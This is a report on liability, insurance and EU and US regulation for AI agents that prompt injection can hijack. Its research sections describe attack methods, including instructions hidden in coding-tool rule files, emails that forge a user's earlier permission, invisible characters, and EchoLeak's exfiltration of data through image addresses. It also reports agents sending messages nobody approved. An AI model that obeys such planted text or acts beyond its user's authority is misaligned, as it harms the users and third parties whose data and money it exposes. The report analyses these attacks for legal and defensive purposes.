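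Some companies are selling new insurance policies for AI. Testudo designed one for businesses that use other companies' AI. It covers injuries, property damage, outsiders' financial losses from negligent AI errors, and accidental disclosure of protected information in AI outputs. The accountancy firm could buy it, though the insurer might dispute whether a forwarded invoice is an AI output. Testudo said at the outset that it would not cover companies that develop AI, sell it as a service or customise a model, reasoning that technology policies already cover many of them. That would exclude the software company, and its technology insurer may also be adding AI exclusions.

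### A plan for insuring agents

Trout and colleagues want insurers to take a more systematic approach. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them therefore have an interest in a larger insurance market. They estimate that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They believe insurers working together could offer businesses billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030.

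Under the proposal, insurers would pool data on incidents, model catastrophes, support technical standards and agree on clear policy wording. Before insuring a company, they would test its agents, for example by attacking them, and base the premium partly on the results. They would then monitor the agents during the policy and investigate every serious loss. Testing matters because past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes quickly. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, according to the paper.

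The data behind the proposal are encouraging but limited. The Underwriting Company built an index of incidents from public incident databases, lawsuits and AI companies' safety disclosures, and an index of use from message volumes, business spending and similar figures. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, since (2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.2.

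An insurer could not set a premium from that figure. Total incidents still quadrupled, and the index counts many kinds of incident without measuring their cost. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses are growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a small refund, but a Minnesota solar company has sued Google over AI-written search results that the company says cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

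The plan also depends on governments more than the case for private arrangements suggests. Under it, governments would require reports of severe incidents, reduce legal uncertainty and help cover the largest catastrophes. In one of the paper's own precedents, insurers' safety engineers helped halve injury rates among American workers between 1926 and 1945, but legislators had already clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory.

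### Victims who signed nothing

The caterer took no part in any of these bargains. A contract between two companies generally cannot reduce her rights, so the developer's liability cap would not limit a claim she brought herself. But the contract does not give her a claim either. Coase's argument works only if everyone affected can bargain, and she did not know the assistant existed.

Supporters can reply that liability insurance exists to pay outsiders. If the accountancy firm has to compensate her, its insurer provides the money, which is a real advantage if the firm could not afford to pay. But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if the law doesn't hold the firm or the software company responsible for her loss, their insurers owe her nothing. She could buy her own fraud insurance, but she would then be paying for a risk that other people created.

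Many countries solved a similar problem with cars by requiring drivers to insure against injuring others. Legislators could require similar insurance for some AI agents, but that would be a new law rather than a private arrangement.

### One flaw and thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000 to a hijacked agent. If the hijackings are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing €10 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. A premium of €1,300 per firm would cover the claims almost every year.

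Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that somebody finds a flaw that works against all of them. The average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one, when premiums bring in only €13 million.

Real losses would fall between these extremes. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so many policyholders share the same weaknesses. But an attacker still has to reach each firm, and a firm whose assistant can only draft replies will lose less than one whose assistant can make payments. Limiting what agents can do therefore also makes them easier to insure together.

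Insurers can also manage the risk by limiting each payout, buying insurance of their own, or selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that.

For now, the paper advises insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. That would protect the insurer, but it could leave the accountancy firm without cover in an attack that hits everyone at once, while the liability caps in the contracts keep most of the cost away from the developer. It would also be hard to tell which losses are excluded. If an assistant obeys a stranger's email, the insurer could blame the model and the firm could blame the product built around it. The paper warns that insurers cannot enforce such an exclusion without logs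 showing what happened.

### Customers who cannot bargain

A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap. A small accountancy firm usually accepts the standard terms, and a shop that sends its product list to OpenAI accepts a total cap of $1,000 under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*. Large companies can also set up their own insurers, known as captives, to cover what the market excludes. Fenwick recommend considering a captive, but setting one up is hardly practical for a firm with five employees.

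Competition can improve standard terms without individual bargaining. When business customers worried about copyright lawsuits in 2023, several AI companies began offering to defend them, and small customers got the same promise as many large ones. Demand for protection against other AI losses also seems strong. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. But so far, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its standard terms to cover claims over a hijacked agent.

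Insurers could also bargain on small firms' behalf by refusing to cover unsafe products. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and they made its mark a condition of coverage before legislators adopted it. A shopkeeper who bought a lamp with the mark did not have to negotiate with the manufacturer or understand the wiring. Trout and colleagues want a similar standard for AI agents, with independent auditors to check them.

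## Whether the rules cover models, online services and agents

An AI assistant can be a product under one law and a service under another, and this classification can determine whether anyone had a duty to make it secure. Suppose the software company sells its email assistant in two versions, one that the accountancy firm installs on its computers and one that opens in a web browser. The CRA generally covers only the installed version, even though both use the same model, read the same inboxes and follow the instructions in the same stranger's email.

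### Where the software runs

Under the guidance the Commission adopted on 27 July 2026, software is a product if a company supplies it to users who run it on their own systems. Software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user", as Lewis Silkin quotes the guidance, is not a product for that reason alone.

The Commission does not count websites as products, even though a browser runs part of every website's code on the user's own computer. Addleshaw Goddard explain that a browser extension counts, while a progressive web app (a website that people can add to their phone's home screen) does not. A company could therefore take its assistant outside the CRA by repackaging it as a web app, although a browser-only assistant usually has less access to the files on a customer's computer.

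Installed programs often rely on servers, so the CRA covers some remote software too. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's guide, it covers remote processing if the product needs it to perform at least one function and the manufacturer developed the software itself or had it developed under its responsibility. Any function counts, even setting up an account, and it doesn't matter who operates the servers. If the software company writes its own program for sorting messages and runs it in a rented data centre, that program counts as part of the assistant.

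The model usually isn't covered as part of the email assistant, because the software company did not develop it. The assistant sends each email to the model developer's servers and gets text back. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) defined "under its responsibility" narrowly. A supplier's software qualified only if the supplier built it solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications, and the manufacturer owned it. A licensed service with slight changes would not qualify. In the draft's example, a banking app included a customer-support chat that another company had written and ran. The bank had to treat the chat like a bought-in component by assessing its risks, checking the supplier and keeping the chat away from core banking functions. Schutzwerk describes similar treatment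 of an outside storage service under the final guidance.

On that reasoning, the software company must protect its assistant against a model that follows strangers' instructions, while the developer has no CRA duties for the model it hosts. This makes some sense, because the software company decides whether the assistant can send invoices without asking, and CMS argue that with a commercial model the weakness typically lies in how a manufacturer integrates it. But only the developer can retrain the model, so each manufacturer that uses it may have to work around the same flaw. The developer can also change the model overnight. Under the March draft, such a change would not make the assistant a new product, though the manufacturer might have to reassess the risks. Linklaters, another law firm, noted at the time that the draft did not fully resolve how the CRA applies to cloud providers in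 their own right.

### How the PLD draws the line

The PLD covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud or by subscription, so the browser version of the assistant is a product under the EU's compensation rules. It is not a product under the EU's security rules. Legislators left the security of online services mainly to NIS2, but an injured person suffers the same harm wherever the software ran.

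The hosted model probably counts as well, because under the PLD a component can be intangible and can be connected to the product instead of built into it. If so, the developer could share liability for a defective model.

Information is not a product, however. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not strictly liable under the old directive, because bad advice did not make the printed paper defective. A company could use the same argument about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The argument seems weaker for a chatbot, because its software composes the answer, while the newspaper only printed what somebody had written.

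Great Britain's 1987 statute defines a product as goods or electricity. Lawyers have long doubted whether this includes software that people download or use online, so a victim there may have to prove negligence where a German victim would not.

The PLD and the CRA both exempt free and open-source software, but only when it is supplied outside a commercial activity. The activity is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. According to Lewis Silkin, voluntary donations do not make it commercial unless people effectively have to donate to get the software or its updates.

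If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's free add-on into its AI assistant, the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD) makes the manufacturer, not the volunteer, liable for defects in the add-on. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also requires the manufacturer to check the add-on and share any fixes with whoever maintains it.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's security duties depend on what a system is for and how capable its model is. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to raise her score is plainly trying to alter the system's output.

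Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The article requires the developer to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, which matters most for the theft of weights.

The Act requires little security for everything else. Developers of other general-purpose models must write documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The provider of an ordinary chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The email assistant falls under these lighter rules.

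The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI also narrowed one of the criteria for classifying AI as high-risk. AI that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, for example, an assistant that helps the engineer search the manual would not count, but software that controls when the doors can open would.

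Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Digital Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible.

The declaration must still cover AI-specific attacks, so ordinary precautions like encrypted connections and strong passwords are not enough. Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness remain separate. For example, a hiring tool that scores a CV lower because of an unusual font has a robustness problem even if it is secure.

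The rule helps only if the CRA covers the system. The maker of an installed hiring tool can use one set of security evidence for both the CRA and the AI Act. If the maker sells the same tool only through a browser, it has no CRA declaration to rely on and must show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

### Four cases compared

| Case | CRA | AI Act | PLD | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
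| Chat assistant in a web page | Not covered, unless it supports a covered product | Must disclose that it is AI; no security duty for the assistant itself | Covered | Disputed; depends on whether it is a cloud service and on the provider's size |
| Downloaded agent | Covered, including the maker's own servers; stricter checks for browsers | As above, unless the use is high-risk | Covered | The agent is not covered; its maker may be if it also runs a listed service |
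| Freely released model | Disputed; depends on the licence, the business behind it and whether weights are software | Copyright policy and training summary; security only for the most capable models | Exempt if open-source and non-commercial | Publishing a model creates no duty |
| Hiring tool | Covered if installed, not if used only in a browser | High-risk; Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 | Covered, but not for a lost job | Disputed for the maker; the employer only if it is in a listed sector |

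The rules cover chat assistants least. Suppose a company with ten employees builds one on another company's model and offers it only in a browser. The CRA doesn't cover the assistant, the AI Act sets no security requirements for it, and the company is normally too small for NIS2 to apply. If someone hijacks the assistant and it destroys a customer's family photographs, the company may have to pay compensation under the PLD, even though none of the other three laws required it to prevent the hijacking.

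The GDPR fills part of the gap because it requires appropriate security for personal data, but it would not help a customer whose AI assistant deleted a folder of engineering drawings. The risk of paying damages also gives the company a reason to take care, but only to prevent losses that the PLD or negligence law covers.

NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that gives customers remote access to a shared pool of computing resources, which they can administer and expand as they need. Software sold by subscription can qualify. An office assistant with an administrator who adds users and storage fits this definition fairly well, but a free chat box on a shop's website does not. Even if a service clearly qualifies, NIS2 might not cover the hijacking of its model, because the directive is about the security of an organisation's own systems. A model can follow instructions in a stranger's email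 while running on servers that nobody has broken into, and the provider could argue that it had secured everything the directive required.

Among downloaded agents, web browsers get the closest attention. A 2025 European Union regulation places "browsers with AI agent integration" in the Cyber Resilience Act's browser category. The Act lists browsers as important products, so a manufacturer that doesn't follow the recognised technical standards must have an outside body check its product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a product's core functionality determines its category. An email program with an agent is not a browser, so its maker can usually assess the product itself, even if the agent can access a company's bank account.

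Coverage is least certain for freely released models. The CRA defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. A lawyer could therefore argue that a file containing only weights is data and falls outside the CRA. The argument is weaker if the developer publishes the weights with the program that runs them, as developers often do.

A developer's duties also depend on the model's licence. The CRA defines open-source software as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, and whose source code is public. Meta's licences for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A model with restrictions like that probably isn't open-source under the CRA, even though most people can download it for free. A developer that released such a model as part of a business could have a manufacturer's full duties.

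A model with a truly open licence can still be commercial if its developer uses it to make money from something else. The CRA's preamble includes software platforms through which a manufacturer sells other services, and technical support priced above its costs. But Orrick reports that, under the guidance, offering optional paid support does not place free software on the market. It adds that a company offering nearly identical free and paid versions has only a steward's lighter duties for the free one, and authorities cannot fine stewards. A developer that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model on its own servers could rely on that rule, though an authority might object that the free model advertises the paid service.

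For the hiring tool, the PLD's coverage is nearly useless to most victims, since the directive compensates neither a lost job nor discrimination.

### When a customer becomes the manufacturer

The software company is the manufacturer of the whole email assistant under the CRA too. According to Addleshaw Goddard, anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is its manufacturer, even if they bought every part. CMS say it makes little difference whether the company pays for access to a commercial model or downloads a free one.

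Fine-tuning is harder to classify. It means adapting an existing model to a particular use by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a firm's old emails. Under the CRA, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. CMS consider fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification. Research supports CMS's view, having found that fine-tuning even on harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards.

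Under the guidance, a change is judged by its effect, such as whether it enables new attacks or alters the product's purpose. Teaching a model to make payments would probably do both, but teaching it to write in a firm's house style might do neither. If a change does not affect the security of the whole product, whoever made it is responsible only for the part they changed.

Adding an agent can also bring an old product under the CRA. Suppose a company has sold an ordinary email program since 2026 that is exempt from the CRA's main security duties, and a 2028 update lets the program act on messages by itself. Addleshaw Goddard say an update can be a substantial modification if it materially alters data flows or adds ways for outsiders to reach the product. This update could do both. Orrick say the company would not necessarily have to bring the entire program into compliance.

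The PLD has a similar rule for people who substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control, but they can avoid liability by showing that the defect is in a part they did not change. The PLD also covers companies that develop products for their own use without selling them. If the accountancy firm developed an assistant for its own staff, it could be a manufacturer under the PLD but not under the CRA, which applies only to products on the market.

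The AI Act treats models and systems separately. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The number of parameters stays the same when the same model is trained further, so only the amount of text matters. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would cross the threshold at about 5 trillion. A firm that fine-tunes it on 5 million tokens of old emails would use a millionth of that amount.

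A company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, even without any fine-tuning. For example, it might set up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants. Lawyers can dispute whether a manager who just pastes in a few CVs has changed the system's purpose or only used it.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then give the new provider documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption protects a provider whose customers ignore its instructions, but it could leave the new provider with duties it cannot fulfil alone, such as testing a model it cannot inspect.

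Whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on what information and help the supplier will give. The Digital Omnibus exempts free and open-source tools from this duty, but not free and open-source general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires a developer that publishes such a model for anyone to download to have a written agreement with the maker of every hiring tool that uses it.

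### American courts and the meaning of a product

American courts are more likely to ask whether a claim concerns how something works or the ideas it conveys, and pay less attention to where software runs. In the 1980s two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. The same court had treated aeronautical charts as products and compared them to a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

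In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a New Jersey woman sued the foundation behind an algorithmic risk-scoring tool after a man a court had released before trial allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeal court held that the tool was not a product under state law because nobody had distributed it commercially and it gave judges information and recommendations.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

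The ruling also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its model into the app. That could matter to anyone suing over a hijacked assistant, since the model's developer may have more money than the software company. But the judge decided only that the claims could proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning, and other courts do not have to follow it.

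Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, which is much the same question. In October 2023 a California state judge dismissed product liability claims against companies including Meta and Google over harm to young users, but allowed negligence claims. A month later, a federal judge in the same state assessed each design feature separately and let some of the product claims go ahead. In March 2026 a jury in the state litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent, although the court had refused to treat the platforms as products. A claimant can therefore win in negligence even if a court decides that a service is not a product.

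The distinction in *Garcia* would help victims of some attacks more than others. When a hijacked assistant forwards invoices, the claim is about what the software did, as it would be with a faulty lock, though the caterer's loss would still be purely financial. A parent who bought an unsafe car seat on a poisoned chatbot's advice is closer to the readers of the mushroom book. She would have a better claim against the chatbot's design than against the sentence that recommended the seat.

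Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which treats AI systems as products. Otherwise, state supreme courts will probably decide it state by state.

### What could settle the European questions

The Commission is preparing guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. According to June minutes, the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), the Commission was working with its AI Office on questions companies had submitted and tentatively aimed to finish by the end of the year. The topics include security requirements, conformity checks and incident reporting, so the guidance should help the maker of a hiring tool that falls under both laws. It may not help with the chat assistant or the free model, because the topics in the minutes do not include whether the CRA covers them.

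Some members of the expert group also suggested guidance on how the CRA and NIS2 interact, which could clarify when an AI service counts as a cloud service. The minutes record no commitment to write it. The Commission could address the status of model weights more quickly by adding an answer to its published FAQ. It told the group that the FAQ has, in principle, the same authority as its guidance.

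Neither would bind a court. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively, and it usually needs a national court to refer a question. The first dispute could arise under the reporting duty, which already applies. For example, an authority might fine a developer for not reporting an attack on a model, and the developer might argue that its model was not a product.

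## Whether an agent that can be hijacked is defective

Suppose a family installs an email assistant on its home computer, and a stranger's email makes the assistant delete the family's photographs. The PLD covers both the program and the loss, but the family must still prove that the assistant was defective. Every agent that reads text from outsiders is open to hijacking to some degree. If that alone makes an agent defective, manufacturers will have to pay for every such loss, however careful they were, but if it never does, they will not have to pay even when the design was reckless.

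### How often attackers succeed

AI coding tools are an obvious target because they can run commands on a programmer's computer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested two of them, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, with models from Anthropic and Google. Programmers often download files of rules that tell such a tool how to write code. The researchers hid 314 different malicious instructions in such files and gave the tools ordinary programming tasks. The tools carried out the hidden instructions in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the setup.

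Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. They ran 3,876 attacks on agents that used models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When an outsider planted the instructions, agents built with Google's toolkit did worst, with 55.7% of attacks succeeding. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most robust, but attacks on it still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Agents were more cautious with payment and shopping services than with email and calendars.

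Attackers succeed far more often when they can keep revising their attempts. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked it only to read or summarise messages, so it had no permission to send any. Emails that falsely claimed permission made it send a reply in fewer than 1% of cases. When another AI model rewrote the emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

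These figures show how often skilled attackers succeed against a particular setup, not how likely an ordinary user's agent is to be hijacked, and developers have released newer models since. Two of the three tests also left out an important safeguard, which is requiring human approval before the agent acts. Liu and colleagues let the coding tools run commands without asking, which they say many programmers do anyway. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instructed their assistant to send emails without asking the user first. Whether an agent asks for approval is partly the manufacturer's choice.

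Even a low success rate can be a serious problem, because sending emails costs almost nothing. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working, and the chances are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

### What the defences achieve

Filtering incoming text and training models to resist instructions in it have had mixed results.

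Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on pairs of nearly identical emails. In each pair, only one email falsely claimed that the user had authorised the assistant to act. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did poorly partly because they saw only the email, which does not show what the user has really authorised.

They also compared Meta's Llama 3.3 model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. Neither model sent an email in response to any of 4,300 attacks of a more conventional kind. But when an email falsely claimed authority, SecAlign sent a reply more often than Llama 3.3 did. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training prepared it for a simpler kind of attack.

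Clear limits from the user worked better. In another test, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do an internal task that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and to send a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. The assistant often did both, even though nobody was attacking it. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, two of the three models stopped sending them altogether.

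| What the researchers measured | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings of Anthropic's browser agent, August 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Replies to emails falsely claiming authority, Llama 3.3 | Training against prompt injection (SecAlign) | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Unapproved outside messages, GPT-5.2 | User said outside messages need approval | 65% | 12% |
| Unapproved outside messages, GPT-5.4 | Same | 34% | 0% |
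| Unapproved outside messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 6% | 0% |
| Requests beyond the agent's authority, GPT-5.4 | Agent had already handled permitted requests | 36.2% | 24.5% |
| Requests beyond the agent's authority, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 29.9% | 7.0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the others from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Only the first two rows involve hostile text, so the success of a clear limit in the remaining rows does not prove that such a limit would stop a determined attacker. An instruction to the model is also weaker than a control outside it. Chen and colleagues found that protective instructions reduced successful attacks but did not stop the more sophisticated ones, and they recommend external controls on what an agent can execute.

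Published defences have also tended to prove weaker than first reported. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked twelve of them with methods adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates for most were near zero.

A stricter approach is to stop outside text from changing the agent's plan. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, plans the steps of a task from the user's request before it reads any emails or web pages. In a standard test, it completed 77% of the tasks with a formal guarantee of security, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. But outside text sometimes should change what an agent does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department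 has approved it, which an agent that ignores all such statements would disregard even if it were true.

### Why some attacks will look legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this difficulty is more than a temporary shortcoming of today's models. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the context, including the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. A doctor can properly send a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same idea to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a harmful action seem appropriate by giving the agent false information about the context, without giving it an order.

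Suppose the accountancy firm's assistant receives a request for invoices. Below the request is an earlier message in which the firm's owner appears to say that the assistant may send them. There are two possibilities:

1. The owner wrote the message, and the assistant should send the invoices.
2. The person asking for the invoices forged it, and the assistant should not send them.

If the assistant sees the same text in a real request and a forged one and cannot check which it has received, it must send the invoices with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly refuses the real request with probability 1 − p and wrongly obeys the forged one with probability p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and making the assistant more cautious reduces the second error only by increasing the first.

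Better judgement would not remove the problem, because an attacker can also appeal to the user's real interests. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, the assistant should probably reply. In another test, attackers using mainly this kind of persuasion succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79% of cases, though some broke the rules of the test by claiming that the user had agreed. They rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

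The proof assumes that the agent has no way to tell the two situations apart, that the attacker can make them look exactly the same, and that there is a settled standard for what the agent should do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge they have not shown that such a pair of situations exists for every agent. They expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision. An attacker can invent endless false contexts, and each check covers only some of them.

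A manufacturer can often change the first assumption. The assistant could ask the owner, check for a digital signature, or look in her sent mail for the message she supposedly wrote. The proof shows that an agent cannot always decide correctly from the evidence it has, but the manufacturer helps determine what that evidence is and which decisions the agent makes alone.

The UK's NCSC doubts that a complete fix will ever exist, and developers don't promise one either. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and said that no browser agent was immune. These statements help a manufacturer argue that a perfect agent is impossible, but they also make it very hard for the manufacturer to deny knowing about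 the weakness.

### How a prompt injection became a recorded vulnerability

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions, and put confidential information in the address of an image stored on the attacker's server. The employee's software then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

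Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. In June 2025 it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Companies have since published related flaws there too. Liu and colleagues mention entries for Claude Code and Copilot, and describe flaws that let attackers run commands before the tool asked whether the user trusted the files.

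Microsoft could patch EchoLeak even though the model still could not reliably separate instructions from data. Besides that weakness, the attack needed a way past the filter, access to confidential files, and a route for sending information out. Closing one of these was enough to stop that attack.

Google took a different view of a weakness in Gemini. In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that an attacker could hide instructions in emails and calendar invitations, using characters that the model can read but people cannot see. Google decided that this was not a security bug, on the grounds that an attacker could use it only for social engineering. That term normally means tricking a person, so it seems a poor description of hidden text that affects the software.

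The CRA defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit (European Union, 2024). "Susceptibility" describes prompt injection well. The definition does not require a programming mistake, a CVE number or the manufacturer's agreement that the product is vulnerable. It would cover both EchoLeak and the hidden characters if they affected a product within the CRA's scope.

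A manufacturer that denies its product has a vulnerability may still have to report a hijacking, because the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe incidents, including those that harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Under the Act, reporting alone does not increase a manufacturer's liability, so a report is not in itself an admission that the product is defective, though a claimant could still use the facts in it.

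### Selling a product with a known weakness

From December 2027, Annex I of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will require manufacturers to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could ban every agent that reads emails from strangers. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary can effectively use it in practical conditions, and everybody in the industry knows that such emails can hijack an agent.

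The literal reading is probably wrong, because the same sentence makes the requirement depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment. In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission accepted that manufacturers cannot eliminate cybersecurity risks. It called the rule on known vulnerabilities risk-based and told manufacturers to consider how severe a vulnerability is, how easily attackers can exploit it, and what harm it could do. *Product Risks Today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes the same approach in the final guidance. A manufacturer may have a good reason for a short delay, for example to fix several vulnerabilities in one release.

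A specific attack like EchoLeak is therefore different from the general weakness behind it. According to the draft, a manufacturer can know about an exploitable vulnerability from a public database, a researcher's private report, prominent news coverage or its own tests. It has some time to check whether a reported flaw affects its product. If it confirms that a particular email can make its assistant send out confidential files, it will struggle to justify selling the assistant unchanged. The manufacturer must show that the remaining risk from the general weakness is acceptable for what the assistant does.

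Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer that cannot adequately address a risk may have to change "the product's design, functionality or intended purpose" to comply. Orrick report that the final version keeps this point. Cost alone does not justify leaving a risk that would prevent the product from meeting the Act's requirements. A manufacturer that cannot stop strangers' emails from hijacking its assistant might have to remove the assistant's power to delete files, or at least make it ask first.

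The manufacturer cannot pass the risk to the user simply by adding a warning. Schutzwerk gives the example of a control system with a note telling customers to use it only in trusted networks, which does not replace a proper login. A warning to use an email assistant only with trusted emails would be even less convincing, because the assistant's purpose is to read emails from all sorts of people. The manufacturer could sell a version that reads only messages from colleagues, but it would have to design the product for that use, not just mention it in the instructions.

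The duty continues after the sale. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that a product it must still support no longer meets the requirements, it must correct the product immediately, or withdraw or recall it if appropriate. For an agent, the quickest correction may be to switch off one ability until a better safeguard is ready.

This duty and the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities are binding because they are in the Act itself. The Commission's guidance on applying the Act is only an interpretation, and courts do not have to follow it. Both the Act and the guidance concern what regulators can demand, but the family with the deleted photographs needs to show a defect under the PLD.

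### The safety a person may expect

According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective under the PLD if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The first part depends on what the public in general is entitled to expect, not on what this family expected. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, and the cybersecurity rules that apply to it.

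The second part connects the PLD to the CRA. If the family can show that the assistant did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court must presume that it was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. An assistant sold in 2028 without adequate protection for the user's files could be presumed defective on this basis, but one sold in early 2027 could not, because the CRA's main requirements will not yet apply to it.

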